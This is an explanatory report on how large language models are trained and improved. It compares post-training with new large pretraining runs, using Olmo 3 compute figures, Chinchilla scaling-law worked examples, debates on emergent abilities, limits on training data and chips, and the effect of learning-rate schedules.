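# Post-training and new large training runs: how much capability each adds to AI models, and where each runs out

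## The stages of training and the two routes to a better model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. ChatGPT and Claude both run on models of this kind. A developer who wants a better model can train its existing model further or train a new one from random parameters, usually a larger one on more text. People in the field disagree about how much of the recent progress came from each route, and about how much more either can improve models.

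### From raw text to a finished model

Most companies keep the details of training private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes nearly everything, so its Olmo 3 models are a good case to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. One version of the larger model, called Olmo 3 Think, writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. It is modest by the standards of late 2026, but it went through the usual training stages in the usual order.

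Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents, then filtered out spam and non-English text and removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. With academic papers, code and some smaller sources added, the final mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. The team trained its 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens. During training, the model computes probabilities for the next token. The training program compares them with the token that actually follows and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustments, and developers usually lower it as the run goes on. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question,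 it may answer or it may write more questions.

Mid-training uses the same training signal as pretraining, but on different text. Olmo 3's mid-training mix has 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining volume, and is weighted towards mathematics, code and questions with answers. The team ran this stage twice on the larger model and averaged the two sets of parameters. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents, then increased the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000.

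In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. It still trains by predicting the next token, but now only in the answer. Olmo 3 Think's examples are synthetic (other models wrote them) and contain long passages of reasoning, so the trained model reasons before answering a question. The Olmo team adds a short stage of preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

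In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems without being given example answers. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the better-scored ones more likely. With verifiable rewards, the score comes from something a program can check, such as a correct final answer or a passed test. In pretraining every token yields a correction, but in RL the model may write thousands of tokens for a single score, so the signal takes a lot of computation to get. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and that the processors updating its parameters sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new attempts.

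After that comes use, or inference. The parameters stay fixed and the model generates text one token at a time.

Morrison and colleagues also counted the processor time of each stage, in GPU-hours (one graphics processor, here Nvidia's H100, working for one hour). For Olmo 3 Think at 32 billion parameters the final runs came to this:

| Stage | What goes in | What the model learns from | GPU-hours | Share |
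|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, papers, code | The next token | 1,050,287 | 86% |
| Mid-training (two runs) | Selected and synthetic text | The next token | 29,058 | 2.4% |
| Long-context extension | Long documents and mid-training text | The next token | 23,497 | 1.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (two runs) | Prompts with example answers | The next token of the answer | 18,070 | 1.5% |
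| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers | Which answer is better | 661 | under 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems and a way to score attempts | The score of each attempt | 95,900 | 7.9% |

Experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings took 82% of all GPU-hours in the Olmo 3 project, not counting synthetic data generation, far more than the final runs. This work adds proportionally more compute to the later stages. When Morrison and colleagues include it, pretraining's share of the project's total falls to about half and RL's rises to 17%.

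### Two routes and a blurred line

The first route is post-training, which covers all training after the base model exists, chiefly supervised fine-tuning and RL. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The result, Olmo 3.1 Think, is a better model built on the same base.

The second route is a new large run, which means pretraining a new base model from scratch, usually with more compute than the last one. The step from Olmo 2 to Olmo 3 is an unusual example because the new 32-billion-parameter model is no larger than its predecessor and was pretrained on fewer tokens (5.5 trillion against 6.5 trillion). The new base model still scored higher on the team's composite of mathematics tests (61.9 against 53.9) and on coding (39.7 against 20.5). Ettinger and colleagues attribute these gains largely to a higher share of scientific and technical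 text, and they report a slight loss on general knowledge. A new run also lets a developer change the data and apply whatever else it has learnt since the last one, so comparing two generations of models does not isolate the effect of size.

Mid-training is the main reason it is hard to assign a given piece of training to one route or the other. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, with less data than the first and more than the second. Mid-training data also overlaps with post-training data. In the Olmo team's mid-training mix, about 57% of the tokens come from sources the team labels synthetic. Roughly 8% of the mix is reasoning traces and another 6% is instructions with answers, both of which are also used in supervised fine-tuning. Some of the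 traces come from Google's Gemini, so the results of one model's post-training end up in another model's base.

Authors therefore disagree about where post-training begins. Ettinger and colleagues count fine-tuning on reasoning traces as post-training. Morrison and colleagues count the same runs as part of the shared base, because the version of Olmo 3 that answers without reasoning also builds on them. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, counts mid-training as part of post-training. Mid-training raised the larger Olmo 3 base model's composite mathematics score from 48.4 to 69.7, and those 21 points are credited to the new run or to post-training depending on the definition.

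The clearest dividing line is the finished base model. Mid-training then belongs to the base, while supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL belong to post-training, whatever their data look like. One practice that doesn't fit neatly on either side is continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes next-token training on an existing base model. It resembles the first route because it builds on the existing parameters, but it uses the training signal of pretraining and can involve large amounts of data. Among the long-context phases that Ettinger and colleagues list, some use fewer than 20 billion tokens, while DeepSeek V3.1 used 840 billion. It is best to call such cases "continued pretraining".

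### Measuring compute and ability

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. A rule of thumb for models that use all their parameters on every token is six operations per parameter per token. Two of them (a multiplication and an addition) go into computing the prediction, and about four into working out how each parameter should change. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, compute is therefore about 6*ND*. For the pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 that gives

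6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Post-training's share of compute can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours, so any statement of that share needs its unit. In the RL stage of Olmo 3 Think, the processors that update the model worked through about 18.7 billion tokens, which by the same rule is 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of one percent of the pretraining figure. Yet RL as a whole took about 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Generating the attempts adds some FLOP to the RL total, at about two per parameter per token, but much of the gap arises because the hardware runs far below its capacity.

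The standard measure of a base model's quality is log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss, which is the model's average loss per token on text that it did not train on. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris", and after the first three words the model gives "France" a probability of 0.25, then "is" 0.8, then "Paris" 0.5. The losses are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. If the model gave "Paris" 0.9 instead, the log-perplexity would be 0.57. Lower is better, and a score of 0 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty.

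Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should track and publish this number. He gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The test text was a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and the same models would score differently on other text. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also affects the score. If another tokenizer cut "Paris" into two tokens and the model gave the whole word the same probability as before, the same total surprise would be spread over four tokens. The average would drop from 0.77 to 0.58, though the model predicted no better. Dividing by bytes of text instead of tokens avoids this. The example has 3.32 bits of surprise over 16 bytes (counting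 spaces), or 0.21 bits per byte, however the tokenizer cuts it.

Log-perplexity also leaves out much of what users notice. Pachocki cautions, according to Mint's *Explained*, that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises a model's capabilities but does not lower its perplexity. Text also has some randomness that no model can predict, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi objects that a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture.

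Researchers therefore test finished models. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. The two scores can differ widely. For example, one model might have a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set, while another always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. With 100 attempts, the first solves nearly every problem, because the chance of failing a given problem 100 times in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, while the second still solves only 10%. A wide gap between pass@1 and pass@k means that the model can produce correct answers but does so unreliably, which is why pass@k has become the main measure in the debate on what RL adds.

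Extra attempts use more inference compute, the compute needed when the model answers. At two operations per parameter per token, a 10,000-token answer from the larger Olmo 3 takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, twenty times as much as a 500-token answer. If a model that reasons at length beats one that answers at once, part of its lead depends on using extra compute for every question. Inference costs also affect pretraining. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) says that roughly 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of training compute, and that developers train on far more to get models that are cheaper to run. For the larger Olmo 3, that ratio was about 170.

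### Two claims about where the gains come from

One common claim is that post-training only elicits abilities that the model already has in latent form from pretraining, so that it shows them reliably. Pachocki gives a version he calls simplified, in which pretraining creates a model's capabilities and "targeted elicitation" comes later. An Interconnects essay compares the base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car, which a team keeps for the season while it gains a lot of speed from aerodynamics. The essay's example is a small Allen Institute model whose average score on post-training tests rose from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining untouched. The idea is attractive because a few thousand problems in RL can raise mathematics scores further than millions of worked examples did in supervised fine-tuning, and it is hard to believe that a model learns mathematics from so few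 problems if it knew none to begin with.

The opposing intuition is that post-training can add new abilities, because the score brings in information from outside the model. With enough reinforcement, an approach that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can become the starting point for solving problems that were previously out of reach. Performance in one mathematics project kept improving with up to 14.3 million fine-tuning examples, which also suggests that post-training can add abilities. Interconnects accepts that post-training can teach new skills but says it is hard to tell whether a skill is really new, because the model has already seen so much in pretraining. If post-training only elicits abilities the base model already has, a developer who keeps using an old base will eventually run out of abilities to elicit.

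The other claim is that most of the gains of a large run come in its final phase. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the late phases, which use better data and changed learning rates, as expanding what a model can do. Olmo 3's 21-point jump in mathematics came after the base model had trained on 96% of its tokens. Learning-rate schedules add to the impression that gains come late. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes one called warmup-stable-decay, which keeps the rate high for a long stretch and then lowers it. A model tested while the rate is high performs worse than it would if the rate were lowered first. If the claim holds, a developer who stops a run shortly before its end loses most of its gains.

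But prediction error falls fastest at the beginning of a run, and the last few percent of the text can improve the model only because of the trillions of tokens before them. Mid-training also didn't improve everything in Olmo 3 as much as it improved mathematics. Scores on multiple-choice science questions rose from 72.3 to 75.6, and scores on general question answering rose from 76.1 to 79.4.

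## What a larger pretraining run adds

Developers can usually afford a very large pretraining run only once, so they try to predict its results beforehand. They train many small models, plot each one's final loss against its size and the amount of text it read, and extend the trend to the planned run. The formulas for these trends, called scaling laws, predict loss fairly well, but predicting what a model with a given loss will be able to do is harder.

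### The scaling law, term by term

The best-known version comes from the DeepMind laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens as a sum of three terms:

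*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the lowest possible loss, set by the randomness of text. The second term is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly those two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The DeepMind team estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the third by 18%. Halving the second term takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

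Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Ten times the compute, split evenly, allows about 3.16 times as many parameters and tokens, since 3.16 squared is 10. The size term falls to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, which lowers the predicted loss by about 0.07, to 1.865.

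Hoffmann and colleagues recommend a roughly even split between parameters and tokens. Compute is about 6*ND*, so at a fixed budget 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. In the formula, the extra parameters lower the size term by α percent, and the lost tokens raise the data term by β percent. At the best split these changes cancel, so α times the size term equals β times the data term. If α and β are similar, parameters and tokens should both grow roughly with the square root of compute. Two other methods in the same study gave similar results, including one that compared models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets to find the size with the lowest loss. The results work out to about 20 tokens per parameter.

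This contradicted Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice to use ten times the compute for 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which understated how well short runs could perform. To test their advice, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of the example above. Its training used about as much compute as that of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

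The advice has held up better than the fitted numbers. For Chinchilla, α times the size term is 0.028 and β times the data term is 0.046, so by the published formula the model had far too little text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter. They worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from a chart in the original paper. They got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. The original team confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published version made the formula less accurate still.

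The table gives both forecasts as compute grows from Chinchilla's level, always with an even split:

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 values | Loss, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 1.863 |

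Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the loss above *E* with the original values and about 34% with the new ones. But *E* is higher with the new values, which leaves less loss to remove, so the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053 instead of 0.072.

Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form that, on one large set of runs, cut the prediction error by about two thirds for models larger than those in the fit and by more than half for longer training. It barely helped with the runs furthest from the fitted ones. Those distant forecasts matter most to a developer planning a record run, and they can be far off. *Meta Models* (2026) tests several methods on Delphi, an open set of 88 training runs, by fitting the smaller runs and predicting those with up to 333 times the compute. An ordinary Chinchilla fit missed the loss by 0.149 on average,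 about twice the improvement from tenfold compute in the example above (though on different test text). The Delphi team's own forecast missed by only 0.018.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A fall of 0.07 in loss is larger than it sounds, because loss is a logarithm averaged over single tokens. The better model gives the actual next token about 7% more probability, taking the geometric average. These factors multiply, so it gives a passage of 100 tokens roughly 1,300 times as much probability.

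Chinchilla and Gopher are an example of such a gap. The original formula predicts a difference in loss of 0.057 between them, and the re-fit predicts only 0.026. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU, and 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks. The two models also differed in their optimiser and slightly in their tokenizer and text mix, so the split between parameters and tokens may not explain all of Chinchilla's advantage.

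Small gains also compound in tasks with many steps. Interconnects gives the example of a process with 1,000 steps that must all succeed. At 99.9% reliability per step, the whole process works 36.8% of the time, and at 99.99% it works about 90% of the time.

For models trained on the same text, loss is a good guide to ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one English and Chinese corpus and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they reached it with more parameters or more tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports the same pattern even with randomised architectures, as long as the mix of training text stays fixed.

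The relation between loss and ability may not hold when the training text changes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question-answering test, one corpus seemed to give more ability at a given loss when they measured loss on web text, and the other did when they measured it on program code. So a lower loss doesn't by itself show that one model is more able than another trained on different data.

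### Sudden jumps in benchmark scores

On some benchmarks, scores stay at chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise in larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it.

Schaeffer et al. (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a test accepts only one exact answer, 30 tokens long. The chance that the model writes all of it correctly is e^(−30 × loss per token). If the loss on those tokens halves repeatedly, from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, accuracy rises from 0.2% to 5%, 22% and 47%. The model improves steadily, but someone who looks only at accuracy sees almost no progress and then a leap. A score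 that gives partial credit would have shown the progress from the start.

The arithmetic is right and must account for some of the jumps, but not all of them. Du and colleagues found that scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose above chance only once the loss fell to about 2.2. That figure applies only to their text and tokenizer. They found the same threshold on MMLU when they used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also rejects the conclusion that changing the metric makes the jumps disappear.

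A third explanation is chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, those that learned the skill and those that didn't. The probability of success rises smoothly with model size, but a series with only one model per size can show a sudden jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links these jumps to attention. In models of up to 410 million parameters, a skill appears abruptly when the model learns which earlier tokens to attend to for that task. Repeating a frontier run ten times to measure the role of luck would be too expensive, and it isn't clear that the effect is as strong in models thousands of times larger.

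Whichever explanation fits a given task, small models that score zero give developers no trend to extend. Recent forecasting studies deal with this in different ways. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained 130 models at Apple, the largest with 17 billion parameters. They predicted accuracy *Q* directly from compute *C*, without first predicting loss, using the formula −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α. On 12 popular benchmarks the forecasts missed by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K. This seems hard to reconcile with the results of Lourie and colleagues, who re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the other 28, scores rose suddenly, went up and down, got worse with scale or showed no clear trend.

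Much of the conflict probably comes from what each team tried to predict. Krajewski and colleagues used well-known benchmarks, left out runs scoring less than 5 points above chance, and predicted the performance of models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. Lourie and colleagues counted every task, including those on which small models still scored near chance.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, work on exactly those tasks. They make each problem easier by degrees, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution, so that even small models score above zero. More help turns out to act much like more scale. They can therefore fit one curve to both and read off the forecast for a large model with no help. The Delphi models score close to zero on GSM8K up to 10²² FLOP, and then the one trained with 10²³ FLOP gets 25.9%. An ordinary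 fit to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP came out 13 points too low. The hinted version, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution nudged the choice of each token, came within 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks they tried, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) drops fixed formulas altogether and trains a neural network to predict scores from earlier ones, with an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for standard S-shaped curves.

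Forecasts are improving, but the hardest thing to predict is still whether a larger run will produce an ability that no current model has.

### More compute, or better use of it

A new run's gains come from both a bigger budget and a better recipe. More compute moves a model down the loss curve, while better algorithmic efficiency lowers the whole curve, so the same compute gives a lower loss. Chinchilla was a gain in efficiency. According to the re-fitted law, matching its loss at Gopher's ratio of about one token per parameter would have taken roughly twice the compute. New training text can also change what a model can do at a given loss, as it did with Olmo 3.

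The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, assumes that recipes become four times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer would get the equivalent of ten times the compute in about 20 months without buying more chips. But Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that the best scores attainable at a given pretraining budget kept rising in mathematics but stayed fairly stable over time on four of six benchmarks.

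Comparing models with nearly the same recipe helps isolate the effect of scale. Meta released eight Llama 3 text models within eight months of 2024, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and tmychow uses them to estimate how scores rise with pretraining compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did about as well as that trend predicts for its extra compute, though it disappointed many users.

More compute also doesn't reliably make up for a weaker training recipe. Transformer's late 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that xAI gave Grok 4 a larger pretraining run than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers blamed a lack of the algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. But efficiency and scale multiply each other, so a better recipe is also a reason to do the next large run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic,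 makes this point in the same article, saying that developers want to be sure of the algorithm before they commit to an expensive run.

### The floor and the supply of text

The term *E* is a floor on the loss that no training budget can lower. In the newer of the two fits it is 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, which would leave Chinchilla only 0.157 above the floor. Returns on spending shrink accordingly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a forecast in which the share of computer programs that pass their tests rises from about 65% for a $10 million model to 75% at $100 million, 80% at $1 billion and 90% at $1 trillion. Record pass rates were already higher than those forecasts when CSET published them, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

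The main reply is that *E* is a floor on the error in predicting text, and is weak evidence of how capable a model can become. Krajewski and colleagues leave the floor out of their formula for accuracy, because a good enough model could in principle answer every question correctly, apart from those with faulty answer keys. The floor also depends on the text. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 0.86 on Hacker News discussions, and some of that difference is presumably due to randomness that no model could predict. Training on more code and mathematics therefore changes the floor.

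Pretraining may run out of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and that one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion, about 36 times the size of the pretraining mix the Olmo team put together for Olmo 3. In late 2023, most people expected enough untapped data for at least one more generation of models after GPT-4, and probably two, according to Understanding AI's late-2024 article *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*.

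Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, that useful gains continue to about 16 passes, and that they end near 40. The usual formula, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) takes as its starting point, replaces the token count with an effective amount of data. With *U* unique tokens, *R* repeats after the first pass and a fitted constant *R*\*, it is

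effective tokens = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*)).

If *R*\* is 15, for example, four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are worth one pass over 10.5 times as much. More passes can't raise this multiple above 16.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that the recommended number of passes falls as models grow. Too many passes can also make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens eventually began to memorise their training text, and their loss on new text rose. The formula above does not allow for such a rise.

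People who expect the data limit to be overcome want models to learn more from each token. The same study tunes the learning rate and number of passes together for each model size, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) looks for better regularisation, techniques that discourage a model from memorising. Other researchers have models rephrase web pages, so that training repeats the content in new words, or supplement the limited text in one language with good text in a more common one. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, expected in 2023 that images and other media would also be a fruitful source of data. These methods clearly make the data go further, but most of the controlled tests use models far smaller than the ones that would run short.

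### Chips and time

The size of a pretraining run is physically limited by the number of chips a company can devote to it at once. Leaked figures in Transformer's article suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors for 90 to 100 days. The next milestone that analysts discuss is a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, around 50 times GPT-4's. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 current GPUs, and probably more. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100. If developers get a third of its theoretical speed, as estimates for GPT-4 assume, 200,000 H100s would need about six months. Finishing in three months would take more than 400,000.

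Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. It needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. Few data centres could hold a 10²⁷ FLOP run, and splitting one between sites makes it less efficient. He did not expect a new run of that size until 2027.

People who call this a pause rather than an end cite the data centres being built. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company would have more than a million GPUs running by the end of that year, and other companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. More chips will make larger runs possible, but they are unlikely to restore the old pace. Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times the compute of the one before. To make that jump every two years, a company would have to multiply its capacity by ten each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic.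 Making it every three years might be feasible, though capacity would still have to grow almost fivefold each year.

### The cost of serving a large model

A larger model also costs more to use, because inference compute grows with the number of parameters. Understanding AI notes that in late 2024 Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku.

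This is why developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls deliberate overtraining. Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss with a model half its size. By the re-fitted law, the 35-billion-parameter model needs 3.6 trillion tokens, or about 100 per parameter. Training it takes 30% more compute, but generating each token takes half as much, so the smaller model uses less compute overall once it has served more than about 2.5 trillion tokens. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough to reach the same loss.

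A large training run may also improve a smaller model, even if the company never sells the large one. Understanding AI cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished Claude 3.5 Opus and used it to write training data for the cheaper Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers. Bloomberg had reported delays to Opus, and Understanding AI suspects that Anthropic would have sold it if it had been dramatically better. Both accounts could be true, since Opus could have helped train Sonnet without being dramatically better.

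The argument for selling large models directly is that they may need fewer tokens to reach an answer. Long chains of reasoning are expensive, and tmychow expects that at some point a bigger model will be cheaper to run for this reason. A model with twice the parameters costs about the same per answer if it uses half as many tokens.

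## When in a large run the gains appear

A scaling law forecasts the loss of a finished run but does not directly show how the model improves in the weeks before, which matters to anyone who has to stop a run early. Most of the reduction in prediction error and most of the gain in general knowledge come before the final phase. In some small models, however, mathematics scores can rise more during a short final stage on selected data than during the trillions of tokens before it. The larger open models that Ettinger and colleagues compare already had more than half of their final mathematics score when that stage began.

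### How the loss falls

The data term of the scaling law, *B*/*D*^β, gives a first estimate. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it is the only term that changes as training goes on. With the 2022 values, the forecast runs as follows:

| Share of the tokens | Tokens | Data term | Predicted loss | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 billion | 0.592 | 2.37 | |
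| 10% | 140 billion | 0.311 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 700 billion | 0.198 | 1.97 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 1.12 trillion | 0.174 | 1.95 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.94 | 0.01 |

Going from 1% to 10% of the tokens lowers the loss by about 0.28, eight times as much as the second half of the run, which lowers it by 0.035. With the 2024 re-fit, the figures are 0.23 and 0.022, a ratio of about ten to one. Each tenfold increase in tokens divides the data term by the same factor, about 1.9 with the 2022 values, but the increase from 1% to 10% takes 126 billion tokens and the next, from 10% to 100%, takes 1.26 trillion.

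This is only a rough guide to the course of a single run, because the formula describes finished runs. Its value at 700 billion tokens is the loss of a model whose developer planned to stop there and had lowered the learning rate by then. A run planned for 1.4 trillion tokens still has a higher learning rate at that point, and therefore a higher loss. *EvoLM* (2025) measures the difference on small runs. Checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run consistently scored lower, on both general tests and mathematics, than models whose whole run was 20 or 40 billion tokens. The second half of a real run therefore lowers the loss by more than 0.035, and how much more depends on the learning-rate schedule.

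Some of the late fall may also be memorisation. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a base model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, with about five passes over its mathematics text. For each source of text, the team estimated how much of the improvement between two checkpoints came from tokens the model already predicted with more than 99% probability. A high share indicates that the text is memorised or very repetitive, and the team then limited how often such sources could recur in mid-training.

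### Why lowering the learning rate works so fast

For years most developers lowered the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve, which meant fixing the length of the run in advance. In 2024 Hu and colleagues introduced warmup-stable-decay for a family of small language models called MiniCPM. This schedule holds the learning rate constant for most of the run, then lowers it quickly near the end. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the unusual loss curve that results. The loss stays above that of a cosine run during the constant phase, then falls sharply during the decay phase, often to a lower final value. This curve could easily give the impression that the last tenth of the run produces most of the improvement.

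Wen and colleagues explain why the loss falls when the learning rate drops by picturing a deep valley with a river at the bottom. The model's parameters determine its position in the valley, and its height is its loss. The valley's sides are steep, but the river slopes gently downhill, and long-term progress means following it. Each training step uses only a small sample of the text, so its direction is partly random. At a high learning rate, this randomness makes the model bounce from side to side well above the river, though it still moves downstream quickly. When the learning rate drops, the bouncing dies down and the model settles near the river, so its loss then reflects the progress it has made downstream.

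A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Let *x* be the model's distance from the river across the valley, and let the sides add ½*hx*² to the loss, where *h* is their steepness. Each step changes *x* by −η(*hx* + noise), where η is the learning rate and the noise has variance σ². After many steps the pull towards the river and the noise balance out, and for small η the bouncing adds about ησ²/4 to the average loss. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore removes 90% of this extra loss once the bouncing has settled, but it also cuts the speed along the river to a tenth, because each step covers η times the slope. If a developer lowers the rate too early, the loss falls quickly but the model then makes little progress along the river.

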